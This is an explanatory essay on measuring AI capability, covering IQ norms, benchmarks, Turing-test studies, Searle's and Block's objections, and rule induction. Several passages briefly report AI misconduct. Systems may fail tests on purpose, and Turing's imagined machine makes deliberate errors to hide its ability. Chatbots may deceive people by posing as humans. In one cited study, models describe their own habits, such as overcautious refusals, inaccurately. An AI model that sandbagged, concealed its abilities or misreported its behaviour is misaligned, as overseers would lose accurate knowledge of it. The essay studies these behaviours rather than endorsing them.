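# Judging AI capability by pattern recognition and intelligence tests

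## How human intelligence is measured

The capability of an AI system is what it can do with stated inputs, tools and time. People judge it in two ways. Some look at observable performance, meaning behaviour that anyone with access can record and score, such as answers, actions and patterns of error. Others argue from an internal state, such as whether the system understands what it writes or has experiences. For those who look at performance, it is surprisingly hard to say what recordable evidence would show how capable an AI system is compared with people.

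Psychologists have studied human intelligence for more than a century, and most of the tools for measuring it come from them. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) write that intelligence tests predict academic success, job performance, health, and even length of life, but they concede that nobody has a complete account of what intelligence is. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) describe a survey from the 1980s in which two dozen experts gave two dozen different definitions of intelligence.

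Researchers can measure intelligence anyway because it is a construct, an attribute they infer from what they can observe. Gignac and Szodorai compare it with energy in physics. An examiner sees only that a person picked the fourth picture on item 12 and took forty seconds, and must infer reasoning ability from such responses. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the strength of the evidence that test scores measure the construct. Construct validity becomes a serious problem when the test-taker is a machine.

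For practical testing, Gignac and Szodorai define a person's intelligence as the maximal capacity to complete a novel standardized task with veridical scoring, using perceptual and cognitive processes. "Maximal" means that the definition concerns what people can do when they try, rather than what they do habitually. Overall intelligence correlates only about 0.45 with how much people typically engage in intellectual activity. "Novel" means that the test-taker has had no exposure to the task and ideally does not even know what type of question is coming. "Standardized" means that every test-taker gets the same instructions and procedure. "Veridical scoring" means that experts agree on the answer key, so the score does not depend on who marks the test.

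### From a raw score to an IQ

A raw score is a count of points earned. On its own it has almost no meaning, since 29 points could be dismal on an easy test and superb on a hard one. The norm group supplies the missing part. This is a sample of people, chosen to mirror some population, who take the test under the standard conditions and whose scores then fix the scale. Two numbers from the norm group matter most, the mean and the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the mean). From these comes z, the number of standard deviations between a score and the mean, and from z comes the IQ:

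z = (raw score − norm group mean) ÷ norm group standard deviation

IQ = 100 + 15z

A person with a raw score of 29, in a norm group with a mean of 23 and a standard deviation of 4, has a z-score of z = (29 − 23) ÷ 4 = 1.5 and an IQ of 100 + 15 × 1.5 = 122.5, or about 122. The percentile is the percentage of the norm group who score lower. If scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, 93.3 percent of them fall below z = 1.5, so this person is at roughly the 93rd percentile, and about one person in fifteen scores higher.

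The IQ scale's mean of 100 and standard deviation of 15 are conventions. The word "quotient" comes from an earlier method, in which testers divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so an eight-year-old who performed like a typical ten-year-old got 125. This method doesn't work for adults, because a typical forty-year-old does not perform at twice the level of a typical twenty-year-old. Comparing people with a norm group of similar age avoids the problem. In practice, examiners look up scores in the publisher's tables for each age band instead of calculating them from the mean and standard deviation, but the tables produce the same kind of scale.

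The main example throughout is the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most widely used IQ test for adults, whose fifth edition (WAIS-5) appeared in 2024. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) describes its norm group of 2,020 people in the United States aged 16 to 90, with 180 in each age band up to 69 and 100 in each band above that. The publisher matched them to census figures for age, sex, ethnicity, education and region. The reliability of the full-scale IQ, meaning the consistency of the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, averages 0.97. The usual formula for measurement error gives 15 × √(1 − 0.97) ≈ 2.6 points, so the 95 percent margin is about 5 points either way. The person in the worked case could therefore be anywhere from about the 88th percentile to the 97th.

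### A position among people

An IQ is therefore a place in a ranking of people, not an amount of something in the way that kilograms are an amount of mass. If the norm group instead averaged 31, again with a standard deviation of 4, the same 29 points would give z = −0.5 and an IQ of 92.5.

The WAIS-5 data show how much a score can depend on the comparison group. Winter, Dale and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, scored every adult age group in the norm sample on the tables for people aged 25 to 34. The group aged 85 to 90 averaged 77.8. The same people average about 100 on the tables for their own age, because the publisher builds the tables to produce that average. An 87-year-old whose performance is average for that age is therefore at the 50th percentile of their own age group and around the 7th percentile of people aged 25 to 34.

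Norm groups also go out of date. For about a century, Americans gained roughly 3 IQ points per decade on a fixed test (the Flynn effect), so people who take a test years later score too high against its old norms. United States courts may not sentence people with intellectual disabilities to death, and the professional guidelines for diagnosis call for subtracting 0.3 points from an IQ for every year since the publisher collected the norms. For the previous edition of the Wechsler adult test, with norms from 2007 and 2008, that comes to about 5 points. But Winter and colleagues estimated a gain of only 1.2 points per decade from the scores of 186 people who took both the previous and new editions. Some took the old edition first and others the new one, so that the effects of practice would roughly cancel out. A second sample of 98 sixteen-year-olds, who took the children's version and the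 new adult edition (WAIS-5), gave the same estimate. The samples are small, and they cannot settle whether the trend has slowed for younger children. Still, the correction that courts apply may now be more than twice as large as it should be.

The IQ scale also has no true zero. CUNY's *Levels of Measurement*, a set of college course notes, treats IQ as an interval scale, on which differences are meaningful but ratios and percentages are not. So an IQ of 140 does not mean someone is twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70. Even calling it an interval scale seems too generous, because although fifteen points always correspond to one standard deviation of people, nothing guarantees that going from 85 to 100 takes the same extra ability as going from 130 to 145.

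The top of the scale has a further weakness because the norm group is small. In a band of 180 people, a normal curve predicts an average of about four people above 130 and 0.25 above 145. In the whole sample of 2,020, it predicts fewer than three above 145. Scores that high therefore depend more on the assumed shape of the curve than on results from people who took the test.

### The abilities behind the total

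A single IQ score combines quite different kinds of performance. In the 1940s, Raymond Cattell divided intelligence into fluid and crystallized ability, the oldest division still in use. Fluid ability is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge, while crystallized ability is the use of what a person has already learned, such as vocabulary or school mathematics.

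A puzzle from Cattell's student John Horn can be solved with either crystallized or fluid intelligence. A hospital has 100 patients. Some of them, an even number, have one leg and wear one shoe. Half of the others, who all have two legs, are barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who learned algebra at school writes x for the number of one-legged patients and gets x + 2 × (100 − x)/2 = 100. A child who knows no algebra might notice that if half the two-legged patients wear two shoes and half wear none, they average one shoe each, as the one-legged patients do, so the total is 100. A scorer who sees only the answer "100" cannot tell which ability produced it.

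Psychologists have since extended Cattell's pair into a much longer list, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. Niileksela, Hajovsky and colleagues (2026) describe its current form in *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*. The general factor, g, is at the top. It is a statistical summary of how people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The model has 17 broad abilities below g, and more than 70 narrow abilities below those. *Intelligence across humans and machines* (2023) lists induction, or working out a rule from examples, as a narrow ability under fluid reasoning, alongside sequential and quantitative reasoning.

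The name "Cattell–Horn–Carroll" suggests more agreement than there was. In *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, McGrew (2023), who worked with both Horn and John Carroll, recounts that the test author Richard Woodcock brokered the joint label in 1999 for practical reasons, and that neither Horn nor Carroll was happy with how people came to read it. Horn did not believe that g was a real ability. Critics have also called the model circular, because the people who wrote the Woodcock–Johnson test batteries designed them around the theory and then used the resulting data to confirm it. McGrew, who was one of them, accepts the gist of the complaint for the early years. His best evidence that it no longer holds is a later analysis of six batteries, with more than 3,900 people, which supported the model's classification of 65 out of 66 tests.

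An intelligence battery is a collection of short tests that samples from such a list. The WAIS-5 has 20 of them, called subtests, and seven make up the full-scale IQ:

- Vocabulary and Similarities ask for the meanings of words and for what two words have in common.
- Block Design asks the test-taker to copy a pattern with coloured blocks against the clock.
- Matrix Reasoning shows an array of pictures with one missing and asks which option completes it, the format made famous by Raven's matrices.
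- Figure Weights shows a set of scales and asks which shapes would balance them.
- Digit Sequencing asks the test-taker to repeat spoken digits in ascending order.
- Coding asks for symbols copied from a key as fast as possible.

The seven subtests take about 45 minutes, according to the publisher, Pearson. Two are verbal and two test fluid reasoning. This mix is a choice, and a battery with other proportions would rank the same people somewhat differently.

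The battery also reports five indexes, each corresponding to one broad ability in the model. The table lists the eight broad abilities that Niileksela and colleagues define, alongside the average index scores that Winter and colleagues found at four ages. All the scores are based on the norms for ages 25 to 34.

| Broad ability | What it covers | 20–24 | 45–54 | 75–79 | 85–90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
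| Comprehension-knowledge (crystallized) | Understanding and using knowledge a culture values | 100.1 | 103.2 | 101.4 | 91.7 |
| Fluid reasoning | Solving novel problems without learned methods | 100.6 | 94.4 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Visual processing | Using mental images to solve problems | 101.6 | 96.4 | 83.4 | 77.6 |
| Short-term working memory | Holding and manipulating information for a purpose | 99.0 | 97.6 | 90.4 | 82.5 |
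| Processing speed | Doing simple tasks quickly and accurately | 103.0 | 96.7 | 80.4 | 73.2 |
| Long-term storage | Storing information in long-term memory | no index | no index | no index | no index |
| Retrieval fluency | Getting at stored information quickly | no index | no index | no index | no index |
| Auditory processing | Distinguishing and working with sounds | no index | no index | no index | no index |

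The first two rows are the best reason to take Cattell's distinction seriously. People in their late seventies score slightly above young adults on verbal comprehension and more than a standard deviation below them on fluid reasoning. If both indexes measured the same ability, they would fall together. The age groups are made up of different people, all tested in 2023 and early 2024, so some of the gap may come from differences between generations rather than ageing. Education is the most obvious such difference, but adjusting for it moved the averages by less than three points. The full-scale IQ for the late seventies, 86.8, does not show the contrast between the two indexes.

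### Benchmarks, models and harnesses

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. It resembles an intelligence test but usually lacks a norm group. Suppose the test in the worked case had 40 one-point items. On a benchmark, the result would be only the raw score of 29 out of 40, or 72.5 percent. This score has a real zero, so one system can be said to have solved twice as many tasks as another. But it doesn't show how a system ranks among people, because 72.5 percent could be above or below every person's score, depending on the tasks. Some benchmark makers therefore also publish a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. A baseline can partly replace a norm group, to an extent that depends on who was tested.

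Benchmarks also vary in conditions that a Wechsler examiner would hold fixed. One tester may allow a single attempt per problem, while another gives credit if any of four attempts succeeds. A system that solves each problem half the time, with independent attempts, scores 50 percent under the first rule and 94 percent under the second. Novelty is even harder to guarantee. Gignac and Szodorai use almost the same definition of intelligence for machines as for humans, replacing perceptual and cognitive processes with computational algorithms, so the task must still be new to the system. But many benchmark items are public, and copies can end up in a system's training data, a problem known as contamination.

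An AI system's test score can depend on both the model and its harness. A model is the trained program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The harness is the software around it, which feeds it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. In Digit Sequencing, a person has to hold the digits in memory, and the subtest would be pointless if they could write them down. A harness that saves the digits to a file and sorts them with one line of code would earn full marks without showing how much the model can hold in memory. That score may be a fair measure of what the whole system can do in use, but it is a poor comparison with a person who couldn't write anything down. If two models run in different harnesses, the difference between their scores could come from the models or the harnesses.

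## The case for judging by observable performance

Harnesses and norm groups are worth arguing about only if performance is the right thing to look at in the first place. The case that it is rests on four premises:

1. What a system does decides how useful and how dangerous it is.
2. Anyone with access to a system can check its performance.
3. People judge one another's intelligence from behaviour too.
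4. There is no agreed test for whether a system understands anything or has experiences.

People draw two different conclusions from these premises. The modest claim is that performance is the best evidence of capability. The strong claim is that intelligence is nothing but performance, so anyone who knew everything a system does and would do would also know whether it is intelligent. Someone can accept the modest claim without the strong one, just as a doctor can treat a thermometer reading as the best evidence of a fever without thinking that the reading is the fever. The most famous objections to behavioural tests seriously weaken only the strong claim.

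### How well the premises hold up

The first premise is easiest to defend where money is at stake. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) only by performance, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that, under a contract revised in October 2025, Microsoft has the right to use OpenAI's technology first in products until OpenAI reaches AGI. An expert panel must verify any announcement that it has. Danger also depends on performance. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, argue that a system able to pass for a person can deceive people and replace them in some roles, whether or not it is intelligent. If a chatbot poses as a relative and takes someone's savings, the loss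 is the same whether or not the chatbot understood anything.

Performance on a test is weaker evidence of what a system can do elsewhere. Success usually shows that the system can do the task under the test's conditions, but failure shows much less, because a capable system might have needed another prompt or more time, or might have failed on purpose. Evidence about a system's inner mechanism can sometimes narrow this gap between performance and competence.

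The second premise is mostly true. Jones and Bergen published the full transcripts of their games, so anyone who doubts the results can read what the judges read. But when they wanted to repeat the experiment with a longer time limit, OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4.5, the model that had performed best in their tests, so they used GPT-5 instead. Outsiders can check a model's performance only while the company gives them access to it. They also usually can't see the training data, so they can't rule out contamination.

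Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) gave the third premise its classic form. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had insisted that a machine could equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. A may believe that A thinks and B does not, while B believes the reverse, and neither can settle the matter. Turing wrote that people instead adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

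In 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues applied the same reasoning to language models in a comment in *Nature*. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, they set out tiers of increasingly demanding evidence, the kind people already use to judge one another. The lowest tier is adequate conversation. The next includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the top is revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that the leading models already met the first two, and concluded that if individual humans have general intelligence, so do these models.

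Performance is evidence of ability in machines as well as in people, but each performance by a machine is evidence about a narrower range of tasks. When a stranger answers a hard question well, the listener also knows that the stranger has a human brain and upbringing, and infers other abilities from experience with other people. An adult who can do long division, for example, can almost certainly count change. Nobody has the same grounds for such inferences about a machine, whose abilities may come in combinations that no person shows. This is why construct validity becomes such a problem for machines.

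The fourth premise holds better for experience than for understanding. Teachers test understanding by asking students to explain an answer, defend it and apply it to a changed case. Turing illustrated this with an imaginary oral examination on a sonnet, in which the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and then tries "a winter's day". Someone who has only memorised the poem will soon run out of good answers. If "understanding" means whatever lets someone cope with such questions, there is a behavioural test for it. No test exists if it means something that could be missing while every answer stayed right, and the same is true of experience. Pothos and Widdows count self-awareness among the four ingredients that, along with language, make the greatest human achievements possible, but they describe chatbots' lack of it only as "apparent".

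This premise does not establish the strong claim by itself, because the lack of a test for one thing does not make something else a good measure of it. The modest claim avoids this problem because it concerns capability, which is what a system can do. For example, the best evidence that a system can translate Finnish is seeing it do so.

### Bridgman, Boring and Turing

The nearest thing to such an argument is operationalism, which the physicist Percy Bridgman set out in *The Logic of Modern Physics* in 1927. Bridgman held that a concept means the same as the set of operations used to measure it. To know what "length" means is to know how to lay a measuring rod along an object and count. He accepted the awkward consequence that the "length" astronomers measure using light, because they cannot lay rods to a star, is strictly speaking a different concept from the length of a table.

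Under operationalism, every intelligence test defines its own kind of intelligence. No test could then be bad, because each would perfectly measure whatever it measures, and there would be no reason to assess construct validity. Operationalism also makes the general factor, g, hard to explain. If vocabulary tests and matrix puzzles measure separate things by definition, it is unclear why the same people tend to do well on both.

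The psychologist Edwin Boring had put the idea more bluntly in 1923, when he wrote in *The New Republic* that intelligence is what the tests test. He called this definition narrow and offered it as a starting point, to keep until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. People have quoted the line ever since as either a hard-headed definition or a confession that the field is empty, but in context it is much closer to the modest claim.

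Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a party game. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight, and an interrogator (C) exchanges typed messages with both to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between the man and the woman, so the error rate in that game is the baseline for judging the machine.

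Many later contests used a different standard, based on a misreading of Turing. He predicted that by around 2000 computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that this was a separate forecast, not the pass mark.

Two passages in Turing's paper make more sense if good performance is strong evidence of thinking than if thinking consists in the performance. The philosopher Ned Block takes the second view of Turing in a text for edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, describing the test as a behaviourist definition of intelligence. Turing's remark that the original question is "too meaningless to deserve discussion" seems to support Block's reading. But Turing also considered the objection that a machine might do something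 that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Such a machine could lose the game, and if the test defined intelligence, it would therefore not be intelligent. Yet Turing called the objection very strong, and answered only that nobody need worry about it if a machine does play well. He also granted that there is a mystery about consciousness, and denied only that anyone must solve it before answering his question.

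### What Turing tests have found

Jones and Bergen ran the most thorough tests so far. Each judge used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. The tests included 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants, who played 1,023 games in total. Judges who were only guessing would pick the machine half the time.

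The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. All three models played with a basic prompt telling them to convince the judge that they were human. Two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B, also played with a persona prompt telling them to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In a later round, 205 more people played 396 games of fifteen minutes each.

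*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely. The researchers put participants in separate rooms at a New Zealand university, set no time limit, and also ran the man–woman game, which other studies had skipped. They tested GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, also with no time limit. Each judge put at least three questions to a person and to the model before giving a final verdict, and the games lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

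| Test | Machine | Time limit | Games | Judge took the machine for the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 5 minutes | 254 | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen | LLaMA-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 5 minutes | 247 | 56% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 5 minutes | 141 | 36% |
| Jones and Bergen | ELIZA | 5 minutes | 133 | 23% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4o, basic prompt | 5 minutes | 125 | 21% |
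| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5, persona prompt | 15 minutes | 150 | 59% |
| Jones and Bergen | LLaMA-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 15 minutes | 151 | 56% |
| Jones and Bergen | ELIZA | 15 minutes | 95 | 17% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | none | 37 | 3% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | none | 36 | 44% (8% undecided) |

GPT-4-Turbo fooled one judge in 37. In the man–woman game, the judges were right in only 16 of 37 games, so the men fooled 57 percent of them, and by Turing's standard the machine failed badly. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other researchers got better results for machines, but that seems unlikely to be the main reason. Temtsin's games against the computer lasted 14 minutes on average, and the longer ones were no more likely to end in a correct answer. GPT-5 and LLaMA did well in 15-minute games. The choice of model and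 the prompt probably matter more, since Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to use formal language, while Jones and Bergen asked for slang.

The Finnish result points the same way, but less decisively than it seems to. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that Finnish judges would beat chance, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English. Instead, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With only 33 firm verdicts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the judges' accuracy runs from about 35 to 69 percent, so they may still have been somewhat better than chance. Judges who relied on language were wrong more often than right, typically because they took colloquial Finnish for a sign of a human. Those who probed for known weaknesses of language models did best, though this could be due to luck.

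Results from two harder versions are less clear. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who judged spoken dialogues were right 73 percent of the time, so machines were still recognizable by voice fairly often. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate a member of their team, using ten years of private messages, and asked friends and colleagues to pick out the real person. Judges chose the system over a human friend's imitation in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose the real person over the system in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, either result could easily be chance.

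A machine can therefore pass Turing's test, at least in text and with a suitable prompt, but passing is surprisingly weak evidence of how capable it is. GPT-4.5's score rose from 36 to 73 percent when its prompt included a paragraph about slang and shyness, which taught it no new skill. GPT-4o, which can write software and explain physics, did no better than a rule-based program from the 1960s. Only 12 percent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, and judges were unusually accurate when they decided a witness was human because the witness didn't know something. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness more directly than intelligence.

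In Turing's specimen dialogue for the imitation game, the witness takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. He later explained that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would expose it. The game is a poor measure of capability because it rewards machines for hiding what they can do, and this problem grows as machines improve.

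This is a problem with one behavioural test, not with behavioural tests in general. The imitation game measures performance at imitation, which matters a great deal to anyone worried about fraud. To find out whether a system can prove theorems, an examiner should give it theorems to prove. If the problems have agreed answers, the result also doesn't depend on who is judging. In the imitation game, the same model, LLaMA with the persona prompt, fooled 65 percent of the Prolific judges but 45 percent of the undergraduates.

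Scientific American notes that GPT-4.5's success barely made the news, and cites cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's view that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever machines meet the existing definition. Some of this is surely wounded pride. But people may also have learned something, as they did when a chess program that beat the world champion turned out to be useless for anything else. Either way, the habit is a good reason to write down what a result will count for before running the test.

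### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known objection to the strong claim in 1980. In his thought experiment, someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person inside looks up the characters by their shape, copies out the characters the rulebook prescribes, and passes them back. The replies are as good as a native speaker's, yet the person understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer does not understand Chinese merely by running a program, because it also handles symbols only by their shape.

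The most popular answer, the systems reply, is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rulebook and notes. The person is like one component of a computer, and nobody expects a component to understand Chinese. Searle responded that the person could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in their head, and would then be the whole system but still not understand a word. Defenders can answer that two systems would now share one head, and only one of them would understand Chinese. Both this and memorising a rulebook that covers every possible conversation sound absurd, so it is unclear how far anyone should trust their intuitions about such a case.

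The robot reply adds cameras and arms, so that the symbols connect to the things they stand for. Searle answered that a camera feed would reach the person in the room as more symbols. Others raised the problem of other minds: if behaviour can't show that the room understands Chinese, it can't show that a Chinese speaker does either. In response, Searle drew a useful distinction between how people know that others understand and what they are attributing to others when they say so. He said his question was the second.

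The Chinese room is therefore a fairly good objection to the strong claim, though far from conclusive. It doesn't count against the modest claim, because Searle grants from the start that the room answers as well as a native speaker, so anyone with questions in Chinese could rely on it. Segersven and Henttonen complain that objections of this type understate how much competence fluent conversation takes. That is a fair reply to people who use the Chinese room to argue that a fluent machine can't do much, but it doesn't refute Searle, who grants the room that competence.

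### Block's lookup table

Block's objection is more precise because it describes a mechanism that almost everyone agrees is stupid. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) defends psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation with only one of them being intelligent.

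Block's example is a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. Programmers write down every possible conversation of some fixed length in which one side responds sensibly to whatever the other side types. When a judge types an opening line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that line and prints the next one. When the judge types again, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on until time runs out. The machine would pass any test of that length. Block concluded that it would be about as intelligent as a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking.

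Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist who defends behavioural tests, calls memorisation the best argument against them in *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015). His answer starts from the size of the table. Suppose that a conversation is 1,000 characters long, about a third of a page, and that each character is one of 30 symbols. The number of possible strings is

30^1000 = 10^(1000 × log₁₀ 30) ≈ 10^(1000 × 1.477) = 10^1477

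The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so even if each atom could store a whole conversation, the table would need the atoms of about 10^1397 universes.

This count is too high, because most of those strings are gibberish and the machine needs only one good reply to each message, but correcting it doesn't help much. The judge can type anything, and Jones and Bergen found that judges who typed nonsense were among the most accurate. If the judge types half of the 1,000 characters, the table must cover 30^500 possible inputs, or more than 10^738. The number is smaller if the judge sticks to ordinary English. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that each further character of English text carries only about one bit of information, as much as a coin toss, because the earlier characters make it so predictable. This leaves 2^500 inputs, or about 10^150, which is still 10^70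 times the number of atoms.

On this last and most generous count, a table would need more atoms than the universe has once the judge has typed about 266 characters, or roughly fifty words. In the fifteen-minute games, a typical conversation had 22 messages, about half of them from the judge. A table would therefore fail in a typical game if the judge's messages averaged more than about 24 characters.

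Shieber (2006) concludes that the Turing test still works if people accept a slightly weaker kind of proof. A pass cannot prove with logical certainty that the machine isn't a lookup table, but it can give statistical proof, on the weak assumption that the machine is small enough to exist in the real world. A table that covered half of all the conversations a judge might start would have a 50 percent chance of getting through one conversation, but only about one chance in a thousand of getting through ten that the judge picks independently, and one in a million of getting through twenty. In *The Turing test as interactive proof* (2007), Shieber tries to do justice both to the philosophers who think the test hopelessly flawed and to the feeling that it would be "nothing but our orneriness" to deny intelligence to a machine that really passed.

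This calculation rules out only a complete table. A real language model could still answer common questions from memory and answer unusual ones by some other method, or badly. A judge who asks only common questions would not notice. The statistical argument depends on asking questions that nobody could have prepared for.

The calculation doesn't save the strong claim either. A definition has to hold for every possible case, including machines that nobody could build, so Block needs only one imaginable machine that behaves intelligently without being intelligent. The paper *Behaviorism and psychologism* offers a more ambitious reply to Block, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. A table of fixed length can't produce replies after its last line, so its potential behaviour is not really the same as a person's. But a person's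 replies also end, and Block's defenders can make the table long enough to cover a human lifetime. The strong claim then seems to be in real trouble, although the modest one loses nothing that matters in practice.

### Experience, self-description and mechanism

Block's machine fails because of its mechanism, the physical process that turns questions into answers, and an engineer who opened it up could see this. Jefferson asked for felt emotions, which no engineer knows how to find. People often group mechanism, felt emotions and a model's descriptions of itself together as claims about what goes on "inside" a system, but each relates to performance differently.

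Claims about how a system works often imply testable claims about its performance. Critics say that language models merely recombine patterns from their training data without understanding. As Johnson reports the argument, the models must therefore fail on truly new problems. An examiner can check this by writing new problems. If the models solve them, either the critics are wrong about the mechanism or recombining patterns can do more than they thought. An examiner who only wants to know what a system can do may not need to ask how it does it. Google DeepMind's cognitive framework, for example, scores only what a system does.

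Asking a language model about itself is a tempting shortcut because it will readily answer. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested how closely such answers match behaviour. Earlier researchers had given models human personality questionnaires and found a poor match, but that may be because human traits are the wrong way to describe a chatbot. Contreras therefore wrote 300 questions about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every question 30 times.

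The answers were very consistent and fell into five traits: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to ordinary requests. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of these replies for the same traits. Three language models also rated the full set between them, and none rated models from its own developer.

The models' descriptions of themselves barely matched how people rated them. The average correlation between the two was 0.09, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Even with the noise in the human ratings, correlations between 0.55 and 0.78 were possible. People and the rating models agreed with each other much better, at 0.51. Guardedness is the clearest failure, because human raters were most consistent about it and the correlation was −0.14. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself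 as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models this could still be chance, and models that called themselves wordy did not write noticeably more words.

Contreras suggests that training teaches models to present themselves as helpful assistants without making their behaviour fit the description. Whatever the cause, a consistent questionnaire score can't replace observing what a model does. The study covers habits, not abilities, so it doesn't show that models are wrong about which problems they can solve. It is also only indirect evidence about experience, since someone can describe their own habits badly and still be right that their tooth hurts. But observers can check a model's reports about its habits and can't check its reports about experience, so its statement that it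 does or doesn't suffer carries little weight.

A dispute in late 2026 shows that whether AIs have experiences is a separate question from how capable they are. In October the AI company Anthropic announced a ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards its models. *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* (Business Standard, October 2026) reported that the company is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (TechSpot, December 2026) reported that Suleyman later called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models which learn in training that their welfare matters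 will be very hard to control.

Suleyman and Anthropic do not disagree here about what the models can do. Suleyman's worry about losing control of them presupposes that they can do a lot. A better score on a reasoning test would not settle anything between the two companies, because Suleyman could accept the score and still deny that the model feels anything, while Anthropic could accept it and remain as uncertain as before.

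## Pattern recognition and how it is tested

Pattern recognition means detecting a regularity in examples and applying it to a new case. Some regularities are much harder to detect than others, so pattern recognition is not necessarily simple, although people who say that language models merely recombine patterns usually mean it as a criticism.

The easiest form of pattern recognition is sorting items into learned classes. For example, a program trained on thousands of labelled photographs of cats and dogs picks a label for a new photograph. Someone else chose the classes, so the program only has to learn what distinguishes them. Continuing a familiar regularity is slightly harder. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 will continue with 10, because they learned to count in twos as children and only have to notice that the rule applies. The hardest form is rule induction, in which the solver must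 work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples without knowing which features matter.

Rule induction bears most directly on intelligence, because Gignac and Szodorai's definition requires a novel task, while sorting and continuing both rely on something the solver has already learned. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) describes tests of analogical reasoning, in which people apply a rule from one case to another, as uniquely effective measures of fluid intelligence. A program that sorts X-rays well can save lives, but its accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would do on a task it hasn't learned.

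A puzzle tests rule induction only if its rule is new to the solver, and an examiner can't tell from the puzzle alone whether it is. Before language models, researchers often trained neural networks on matrix puzzles, sometimes millions of them, and then tested the networks on more puzzles of the same kind. After that much practice, a network may only have to recognise which of a few known rules applies.

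### A matrix problem, step by step

Here is a three-by-three matrix problem in words. The solver must pick the option that belongs in the last cell:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 white circle | 2 white squares | 3 white triangles |
| Row 2 | 2 grey squares | 3 grey triangles | 4 grey circles |
| Row 3 | 3 black triangles | 4 black circles | ? |

Three rules are at work, one for each feature:

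- **Shade** stays constant along each row. Down each column it darkens from white to grey to black.
- **Number** rises by one along each row and down each column.
- **Shape** follows a rule that psychologists call "distribution of three": a circle, a square and a triangle each appear once in every row and every column.

Row 3 is black, its numbers run 3, 4, 5, and it has triangles and circles but no squares, so the answer is five black squares. Column 3 gives the same answer, since it runs from white to grey to black and from 3 to 4 to 5, and also lacks squares.

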